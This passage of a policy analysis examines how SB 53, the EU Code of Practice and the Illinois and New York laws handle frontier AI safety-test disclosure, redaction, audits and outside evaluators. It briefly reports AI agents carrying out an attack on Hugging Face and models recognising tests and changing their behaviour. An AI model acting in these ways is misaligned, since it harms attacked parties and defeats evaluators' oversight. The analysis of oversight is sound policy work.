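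The Carnegie Endowment's implementation report, by Singer, Ziosi and others, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes at the start of implementation, but the act gives no agency clear authority to make that choice. OES can adopt regulations only on which federal rules may replace the state's incident reporting, and the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the act's definitions. The Attorney General could argue in court that a very vague framework is not a "compliant document" and is therefore also subject to a penalty. Without such a case, the state would have to rely on informal guidance or a new law.

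Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and may change them at any time. After a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The invented developer could therefore raise its limit from 20% to 25% on a Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new framework four weeks later. Until then, readers might compare the model's score with a limit that no longer applied.

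Even so, SB 53 gives the public more than the EU's Code, which commits developers to publish only a summary of the framework, and only where necessary. SB 53 requires developers to publish the framework itself, apart from redactions, and the reasons for each material change, including any that weakens their rules.

### The transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. For a developer below the revenue threshold, the report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, but it need not cover safety tests.

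A large frontier developer must add "summaries" of its assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework, the results of those assessments, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements. The act doesn't define a summary or set a minimum length. Because the developer only has to summarise the results, it can arguably report that the model was below the limit without giving the score.

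The item on third parties also requires little detail. A sentence such as "an outside organisation tested the model for cyber risks" might be enough, without the organisation's name, its access to the model or its findings. The item still has some value, because even a developer that used no outside evaluators must address the subject.

Developers can meet the whole duty by publishing a system card, as many already do when they release a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that these cards vary widely in detail, which can create the false impression that some models are safer than others. The act doesn't require a uniform level of detail, and disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice are "encouraged, but not required".

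California's reporting duty has fewer exceptions than the EU's, because every new frontier model needs a report, even one no more dangerous than an earlier model. The main uncertainty is which updates need a report, since each large developer's own framework sets out how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

Several definitions also narrow what the report covers:

- Releasing a model means making it available to third parties, so a model that only the company's own staff use needs no transparency report. Giving outsiders access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count either.
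- The developer summarises the assessments that it conducted under its framework. If it ran another set of tasks as exploratory research and the model scored 30%, it could argue that the result belongs to a different project.
- Catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer might therefore leave out a test of hazardous knowledge if the answers are in textbooks, even though a model that gathers and explains such material could save an attacker a lot of work.

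### Confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services

Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send OES a confidential "summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from this internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing.

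The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered this filing particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release. Last July's attack on Hugging Face supports that view. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the agents that carried it out ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models.

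The developer has considerable control over the filing. It can propose a slower schedule, and the act gives OES no explicit power to reject one. The phrase "any assessment" means that OES gets a summary only if the developer has made an assessment. The framework must describe how the developer assesses internal risks, and the developer must follow it, but the act doesn't set how often those assessments must take place. If the framework provides for one internal assessment a year, the developer would have little to summarise in the other three quarters.

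It is also unclear what OES is supposed to do with the summaries. The act requires the office to review developers' incident reports but not their internal-use summaries. The anonymised public report that OES must produce each year from 2027 covers only incidents. In the act's early months, the office was still building its system for receiving reports and gave developers contact details to use in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

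OES must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets residents request government documents. The legislature's stated reason is that releasing the information could threaten public safety.

Section 22757.13(e) allows OES and the Attorney General to pass reports of critical safety incidents and reports from employees to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. It does not mention the summaries that developers file about internal use of their models.

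Lawyers could read this omission as the legislature's deliberate choice to keep the summaries off the list of what officials may share. They could also read the clause as adding to OES's ordinary ability to work with other parts of the government, without limiting it. The second reading better fits the act's purpose and its requirement that courts construe it liberally. Under the first, the Attorney General, who alone can sue over a false summary, might have no regular way to see one. But a cautious OES official might still hesitate to share a summary without a clause that permits it.

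### Who can see behind a redaction

Developers may redact their published frameworks and transparency reports where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

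SB 53 requires developers to retain that information but doesn't expressly give anyone the right to demand it. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given the Attorney General redacted records and the authority to request unredacted copies, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The Attorney General could presumably also use an investigative subpoena to ask for the redacted parts of a framework. His office served one on OpenAI in September 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported. The five-year rule ensures that the text still exists when an investigator asks for it, but a subpoena can take a long time to produce results. In its complaint against OpenAI, which concerns security incidents rather than SB 53 documents, the California Attorney General's Office says that the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public material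 and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". OpenAI told CBS News, for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that it had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so.

Readers may lose more information through omission than through redaction. A redaction leaves a visible gap, and the developer has to justify it and keep what it removed. A developer that leaves a detail out of a summary has none of these duties. The invented developer would have to explain why it blacked out the numbers in "we gave the model one attempt at each of 50 tasks", but it could leave out the whole sentence without telling readers that anything was missing.

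The retention rule has the same weakness. It covers only the information that the developer redacted, and SB 53 imposes no general duty to keep the logs, task lists or transcripts behind an assessment. Signatories of the EU Code, by contrast, keep their evaluation documentation for at least ten years. A developer that promised in its framework to keep such records would have to do so. Without that promise, an investigator who asks two years later how many tasks the developer dropped may find no record.

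### False and misleading statements

SB 53 forbids any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not make such statements about whether they implement and comply with their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to the required documents, so it appears to cover blog posts, interviews and the confidential summaries.

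A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was also reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes a claim that no competent tester would make is therefore not protected. This should discourage companies from avoiding checks that might produce unwelcome results.

Large developers face penalties if they fail to publish or submit a compliant document, make a prohibited statement, fail to report an incident or fail to follow their own framework. Running a poor test is not one of the grounds for a penalty. The ban on false statements also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones, so the state would have to use another law against a smaller developer that lied about its tests.

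The penalty for each violation depends on its severity, up to $1 million. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that has just crossed the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so a system card with five misleading sentences might be one violation or five.

The chance of discovery matters as much as the size of the penalty. If a developer thinks the Attorney General has a one-in-ten chance of discovering a misleading sentence and proving the case, the expected penalty for a single violation is at most $100,000. Lawsuits under other laws and reputational damage could cost the developer much more, but they also depend on someone discovering how the developer ran the test.

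#### What the invented developer may publish

The hypothetical developer tested a month-old version, allowed one attempt per task and dropped eight tasks. Suppose its framework sets the 20% limit but doesn't specify how to run the test. The table shows how SB 53 would probably apply to sentences the developer might put in its system card.

| Published sentence | Probable position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
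| "The model was below our limit for hazardous tasks." | Lawful as a summary, although it omits the score |
| "The model solved 12% of our hazardous tasks, below our limit of 20%." | Lawful if the developer has no reason to think the figure gives a false picture |
| "Our test rules out a success rate of 20% or more." | Misleading, because the confidence interval reaches 24% |
| "The model failed most tasks even after repeated attempts." | False, because it had one attempt at each task |
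| "We tested the version that we are releasing today." | False, and a violation if the difference between the versions is material to the risk |

The sentences in the first two rows tell readers the least about how the developer ran the test, and they also carry the least legal risk for the developer. A statement can violate the false-statement rule only if it makes a specific claim about the test or draws a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. The rule therefore discourages exaggeration, but it also gives developers a reason to publish fewer details.

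The sentence about 12% could still be unlawful, depending on what the developer knows. Suppose its engineers repaired the eight broken tasks after the test and found that the model solved six of them, raising the full score to 21%. If the developer published the 12% figure without mentioning this, the sentence would be literally true but would give readers a false picture of the risk. The Attorney General would have a good argument that it was misleading, and the developer could hardly claim good faith.

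The rule would be much more effective with a more specific framework. If the developer had promised ten attempts per task on the release version, the sentence "we completed the assessment that our framework requires" would be false, whereas under the vaguer framework it would probably be true. The developer would also have broken the framework, which is a separate violation.

Someone reading the system card would see the same thing in either case. The company's internal records would show whether the 12% is misleading, but the act doesn't require the company to send them to anyone.

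### What the legislature removed, and why

SB 53 is a narrower successor to SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener also wrote. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess their models before release, keep the results and hire an independent auditor. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that covering only the largest models might give the public a false sense of security and that the bill was not based on evidence about how AI systems develop.

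He then convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group produced, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It argued that policymakers and outside experts need access to what companies learn from their own risk assessments, and compared the situation to the tobacco industry's concealment of its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

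Earlier versions of SB 53 contained more of the "verify" half. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes that the bill's supporters accepted in order to address opposition:

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to OES |
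| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| False or misleading statements | No exception for good faith | Exception for reasonable statements in good faith |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | $100 million | $500 million |

The committee noted that the audits had matched the expert group's emphasis on independent evaluation. It called the final enforcement provisions "much more lenient" than those of SB 1047.

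The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations welcomed the changes but still opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. They argued that quarterly filings on internal use were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from OES. They also wanted the law to exempt confidential information entirely, so that developers would not have to publish redacted documents and justify each redaction. They considered a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked that companies have at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

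The security argument is reasonable for some details of a test. A published list of the questions about making a pathogen that a model answered correctly could help an attacker, and so could a description of how testers got past a filter. The argument is much weaker for the details that the invented developer left out. Learning that a test had 50 tasks, that the model had one attempt at each and that the developer dropped eight would not help an attacker. The business groups themselves quoted the expert group's view that developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, while specific vulnerabilities need more care. Most facts about how a developer ran an evaluation are general details.

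Their objection to the size of the penalty is weaker, because $1 million is a maximum and the amount has to reflect the severity of the violation. An honest mistake about a release date should bring only a small penalty.

Anthropic supported the bill in a letter that the committee reproduced. The company praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of imposing the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It argued that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. SB 53 makes it harder to abandon disclosure altogether, since every large developer now has to publish a framework and summaries. It does less to protect the quality of the tests, because a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

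Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe the act's flexibility as an advantage because companies can fill in the requirements as they work out best practices. Critics wanted enforceable minimum standards. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred New York's RAISE Act as it stood at the time, which required reasonable safety protocols and barred the release of models with unreasonable catastrophic risks. The group also wanted federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce standards. New York has since moved its law close to California's, so for now both states use the more flexible model.

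The Carnegie report makes the fullest case for building on the act as it stands. Ziosi and the other contributors argue that disclosure provides evidence for later rules, though they accept that delaying action may leave society exposed to serious risks. Several contributors have close ties to the system they describe. Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group, has since joined Anthropic, and another contributor now works at OES.

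The contributors also write that the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". This is a generous description of SB 53's provisions on safety tests. The act lets the Attorney General sue over false claims and gives OES a confidential summary, but it doesn't authorise either office to inspect test logs, run the model or order a new test. An official who doubts the figure of 12% would have to rely on powers from other laws, the company's cooperation or an employee who comes forward. The report acknowledges that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" and that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

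Wiener said in February 2026 that audit requirements could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In September, while still governor, Newsom ordered a study of possible changes to the law, including independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

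The expert panel's November proposals would address several of the act's gaps. Under the proposals, licensed verification organisations would turn the new state standards into testing procedures, have access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. From 7 December, legislators can introduce bills based on the proposals, CalMatters reported.

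## Outside evaluators and auditors, and the laws of New York and Illinois

SB 53 does not require outside checks of a developer's safety tests. An external evaluator could check them by testing the model and getting a second set of results. An auditor could instead read the developer's records and judge whether it followed its own rules and described its tests truthfully. The EU's Code of Practice relies mainly on evaluators, while Illinois will require audits from 2028.

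Evaluators and auditors tend to catch different problems. The invented developer reported that its model solved 12% of 50 hazardous tasks, below its limit of 20%. The table shows who might discover what the developer left out.

| What the developer left out | Evaluator with access to the model | Auditor with access to the records |
|---|---|---|
| The model had one attempt at each task | Can allow ten attempts and see whether the score rises | Can see the number of attempts, but not what more attempts would have shown |
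| The tested version was a month old | Can test the release version, if the developer supplies it | Can compare the version in the logs with the released one |
| Eight tasks are missing from the count | Would probably not find out | Can compare the original task list with the published number |
| The model scored 30% in another test | May find the same ability with its own tasks | Can find the result, if the developer kept it and the auditor asks for the right files |

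An evaluator's results also add to the evidence about the model. Suppose the evaluator tried 50 new tasks of the same kind and the model again solved six. The combined score, 12 out of 100, would bring the top of the confidence interval just under the limit. The developer might still have reported its own test dishonestly, and even a clean audit would not prove that the test could find a dangerous ability.

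### Outside testing under the EU Code

Signatories of the Code commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test a model as part of each full risk assessment. They must complete such an assessment before release, and again if something seriously undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable. Appendix 3.5, in the European Commission's text, allows two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.
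- The developer could not find a qualified evaluator, even though it started looking early (for instance with a public call open for 20 business days) and promptly notified the candidates it identified.

Under the first exception, external evaluators may never have tested either the model or its reference model to the Code's standard, because the reference model may be older than the Code.

A developer that uses the second exception must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. For the invented developer, this might mean leaving a wider margin below the 20% limit, but the Code contains no method for calculating how much wider.

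Evaluators should get the same standard of access, information, time and resources as the developer's own testers. Where appropriate, this includes relevant training data, earlier test results and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Without the evaluators' express permission, the developer may not store or analyse their questions or the model's answers. Otherwise it could train its next model on the questions.

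The developer must explain its choice of evaluator in its Model Report, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings. The developer may, but need not, arrange for evaluators to describe their access and resources directly to the AI Office, which would give officials an account that the developer did not write.

Evaluators may get far fewer than the 20 business days the Code suggests for most tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test its Astra model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio narrowed the assessment and ended up with four. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

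SecureBio disclosed the shortfall under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for reporting evaluators' working conditions and conflicts of interest. OpenAI has signed the Code, so the AI Office could ask whether four days was adequate. OpenAI might reply that the Code gives 20 days only as an example and that a narrower assessment needs less time.

NPR also reported that no law requires outside evaluations and that the AI Act only recommends them. This is true insofar as a developer can decline to sign the Code, but a signatory has to use external evaluators or explain to the AI Office which exception applies. Illinois will require outside audits, but the auditor will not have to test a model.

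#### Access after release

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, signatories also give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access once a model is on the market. The evaluators can use the marketed version that is most capable with respect to the risk in question and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and can see both versions' written reasoning where it is available. The developer may provide this access online, on its premises, on hardware it supplies or by publishing the model's parameters.

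With this access, an evaluator could respond to a specific public claim, such as the invented developer's sentence about 12%, by running similar tasks with ten attempts each and publishing the result. Readers without special access still couldn't repeat the test, but they could compare the two figures. The developer need not provide this access if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for that risk.

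Signatories also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. Closing an evaluator's account because of an embarrassing result would presumably break this promise. To be protected, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

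That procedure must not let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. The measure doesn't name anyone to settle disputes over whether a delay is necessary.

The developer also chooses the evaluators and decides how many are enough. It must publish its selection criteria, so outsiders could at least notice a rule that seemed designed to exclude a particular critic.

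The ban on retaliation and the limit on delays appear only in this measure, which deals with access after release. Before release, evaluators depend more on their contracts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can strongly influence what an evaluator tests, when it tests, and what it publishes.

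#### Scoring the evaluators

The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published a report of the discussion on 21 October, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should know the hazard, have the skills to test for it, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

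Workshop participants were broadly positive but raised concerns and suggested clearer criteria for financial and management independence. The report presents the AI Office's current views, which may change. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) limited the workshop to evaluators that developers engage, so the workshop did not cover experts whom the Commission may appoint to test a model.

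A scoring system would make the Code's second exception harder to misuse, because a developer that claimed it couldn't find a qualified evaluator might have to explain why it turned down organisations with high scores. The AI Office has already asked developers about external evaluations in its first formal requests for information, on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

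### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, imposes most of the same duties as California's law: a published safety framework, transparency reports, confidential summaries about internal use and a ban on false statements. Its main addition is an annual independent audit, which has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley, another law firm, describes this in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

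The Illinois General Assembly's final text sets out the audit in these steps:

1. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer hires an auditor every year. A company that qualifies as a large developer later has 90 days before the duty begins.
2. The auditor must be competent, follow generally accepted auditing standards, and have experience of employing or contracting experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment must not depend on the result.
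3. The developer gives the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and it may restrict notes and copies.
4. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The report also lists the audit's staff, methods, types of evidence and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it.
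5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.
6. The developer keeps the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

The state is therefore entitled only to the redacted copy of the report. Even if an official asks for access, the developer provides the report "with redactions". The National Law Review describes developers as sharing "full reports" with officials, but the statute does not require this.

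Another part of the act exempts unredacted audit reports that officials hold from the state's freedom of information law, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps in an investigation. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies share full reports with their boards and, in some cases, with regulators, but Illinois law doesn't guarantee that a regulator will see one.

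#### What the auditor would find

The audit covers compliance with all of Section 10 of the act, so the auditor has to check whether the developer followed its framework, published the required documents and sent the state its summaries on internal use. California has no equivalent check on such summaries.

How much an audit reveals about a test depends partly on how specific the company's framework is. An auditor should report that a company broke a promise to make ten attempts per task, but might find that a company that promised only "appropriate methods" had substantially complied.

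But Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements, which gives the auditor a reason to look further. If the company's engineers knew that the eight missing tasks would have raised the score to 21%, an auditor who compared the logs with the system card could find that the published 12% was misleading, even if the framework was vague.

The act gives the auditor a right of access to "materials" but does not expressly mention access to the model. An auditor could argue that it needs to rerun a test to judge whether a claim is misleading, but the developer could reply that the logs are enough.

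The logs may also no longer exist. Illinois, like California, does not impose a general duty on developers to keep them, and an annual audit might take place many months after a release. By then the developer may have replaced the model. An auditor that found the records missing could criticise the company's internal controls but could not reconstruct the test.

A developer that does not have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same maximums apply to false statements and breaches of the framework, so repeat violations can cost up to three times as much as in California. The act sets no specific penalty for careless work by an auditor.

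Illinois also requires developers to provide their transparency-report summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This should make it easier to compare companies, but it won't help if the summaries leave out the number of attempts. The National Law Review gives 2028 as the start date for transparency reports, although the act applies that date only to the framework and the audit.

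### New York's oversight office

New York's RAISE Act has no audit requirement. Advocates pushed for third-party oversight in both California and New York, but neither final law included it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Apart from Illinois's audit requirement, the three states' laws are very similar in scope and substance (DLA Piper, 2026). Large developers in New York must publish a safety framework and follow it, and Cooley lists transparency reports, risk assessments and incident reporting among the obligations the laws share.

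The March 2026 amendments replaced the stricter original rules of New York's act with disclosure duties like California's. A developer in New York would therefore have much the same freedom as one in California to decide how to run a test and how much of it to describe.

New York's law differs from SB 53 mainly in how developers are supervised. Large developers must register with the state, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees them. California has no such office, and its disaster agency receives the confidential filings. A dedicated office should find it easier to build expertise and notice when one company's reports are much thinner than another's. It would still need access to test records or the model before it could check a particular result.

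Illinois will also have a register of large developers. From January 2027, each must file an annual disclosure statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and must pay a share of the cost of running the act. The state can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file, and will publish a list of those that have filed. With the register, officials won't have to work out for themselves which companies the law covers, but it won't include information about how those companies run their tests.

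### California's laws on verifiers and auditors

California started to regulate AI evaluators in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two laws, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators. AB 1405 creates a state registry of evaluators.

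These laws could help a developer or regulator find a suitable organisation and judge its credentials. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend in November whether the state should set standards for what counts as an adequate AI audit.

Illinois has taken the opposite approach, making audits compulsory without creating a register of approved auditors. At least at first, the developer decides whether a firm meets the act's description of competence. It could cite the firm's California registration as evidence, but the Illinois act gives that registration no special status.

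### Federal pre-emption

A federal law could still override the state laws. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 discourages state regulation of AI in favor of a uniform national policy, Broadband Breakfast reported, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports under a single national standard, according to the National Law Review. In September Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the House AI caucus, was still calling for a committee vote on it, Jefferson Public Radio reported. Illinois's law already allows developers to follow federal rules designated by the state instead of its own, but the state can designate only rules with audit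 requirements that are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter.

### How much an audit can prove

An audit's value depends on how much the auditor can see and how much it has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company; conclusions mainly concern a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
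| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements; also covers risks across the company | Recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a fuller view of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

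The proposal lists access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. It calls for more of this access as the required assurance rises, but does not tie each type to a single assurance level. A few members of the audit team might read very sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system might summarise it for the auditors.

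In the example of the eight missing tasks, an auditor at the first level might have to accept the company's list of 50. An auditor at the second level would see more of the company's internal records and have a better chance of finding the original 58. If the company had deleted the eight tasks from its logs and told its staff to keep quiet, only an audit at the highest level would be designed to rule out the deception, and nobody can yet carry out such an audit.

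The Illinois act doesn't specify a level. Auditors will see unredacted documents and assess the company's internal controls, which suggests a level close to AAL-2. But the act doesn't expressly guarantee interviews or access to model internals, so a narrow reading of "reasonably necessary" could leave an auditor with little beyond what the company chooses to provide.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. The Illinois act requires neither, so a favourable report from an annual audit could stay on a company's website long after the model had changed.

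Some of the proposal's authors have an interest in the growth of auditing. Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, and several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models. But the proposal also recommends a supervisory body that could hold auditors accountable, for instance by revoking their accreditation, so it would restrict the authors' field as well as create demand for it.

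### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company can watch the tests as they happen. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture for embedded third-party evaluation. NPR describes it as the field's first such partnership. The evaluators will have access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was interested in a similar arrangement.

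Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary and does not specify whether the auditor or evaluator would work inside the company, test a model or only review safety practices.

At the end of September, Anthropic had a named partner, while OpenAI had only stated an intention. To judge whether Anthropic has fully carried out its pledge, outsiders would need to know what the evaluators could see, what they found, and whether the company could change their findings. Newsom asked California's expert panel to consider whether the state should require such arrangements.

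Embedding evaluators with the developer could solve some of the problems with deadlines and missing records. An evaluator who was present when the software crashed would know about the eight tasks on the day the developer dropped them. An evaluator who visited for four days might never hear of them, and an auditor who arrived a year later might find no record of them.

However, embedded evaluators depend on the company's cooperation every day. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, in which it promotes the use of Anthropic's AI tools by other companies. According to NPR, the two companies' press releases did not address this potential conflict of interest. Anthropic did not respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

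### Disputes over independent checks

#### Who pays

In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay the auditor. The act forbids payment that depends on the findings, but it doesn't stop a dissatisfied developer from hiring a different auditor the following year. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, the auditor's expected loss from writing it is $1.5 million in fees.

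Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who backed both of California's new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators already feel this pressure. She has heard them say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Brundage and colleagues also call for alternative payment models, along with standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors and a waiting period for people who move between the industry and auditing.

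Paying evaluators from a common fund would end direct payments from developers, but evaluators would still need developers to give them access. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, said in one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. It acknowledged that this free use and its work with unreleased models still give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Pooling the fees would not change that incentive, but a legal right of access would, and so would a rule that someone other than the developer selects the evaluator.

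In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter addressing both problems. They asked companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also suggested giving several groups the same access as the company's own safety staff. If one cautious evaluator left something out, another might publish it.

#### Too few qualified firms

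Andrew Freedman told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. He heads Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted independent verification laws. People with the right skills have often worked with or for the companies they would be checking. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, thinks this overlap is probably unavoidable.

MultiState points out that Illinois's delayed start gives the field about a year and a half to prepare. There should also be few audits at first, because the law covers only a handful of developers. Finding people who are both expert and independent may be harder. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, call for specialists in subjects ranging from privacy to physical safety. An audit under the Illinois act can be narrower because the act's duties concern catastrophic risk.

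The act lets an auditor bring in outside experts, so a large accounting or consulting firm could hire specialists for each audit. That would increase the supply of auditors, but large firms are also more likely to have other business with AI companies. The act bans a "financial interest" in the other party but doesn't define the term. It seems clear that the term covers shares, but it is uncertain whether it covers a deal like Accenture's to promote a developer's products. Which firms are eligible could depend on this.

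#### Paperwork instead of tests

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. This can also make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes inside a company. Bauer-Kahan warns that under a voluntary approach, a company may test its models mainly to reassure the public, which she believes strong legal requirements can prevent.

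Both concerns apply to Illinois. Without the audit, a developer could ignore its own framework for years before anyone noticed. But an auditor could also confirm that a developer kept every promise in a vague framework without asking whether one attempt per task was enough. Stricter standards for the tests themselves would help, but Illinois has no such standards.

Requiring model tests instead of audits would not solve the whole problem either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to know what results mean outside a test's specific settings. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. For these reasons, and because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including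 its security and how it makes safety decisions.

Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. Illinois law partly achieves this for auditors by requiring the audit report to describe the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. Unless the developer redacts that part, readers will be able to see whether the auditor looked at the test logs or only at the company's policies.

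## What developers have disclosed in practice

Until Illinois's audit requirement begins in 2028, people outside an AI company mostly have to judge its safety tests from what it publishes, especially its system cards. On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI published a system card for its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Within days, a watchdog group accused the company of breaking the law. The card shows how much a developer may disclose and how much outsiders can learn from it.

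### Three tests from one system card

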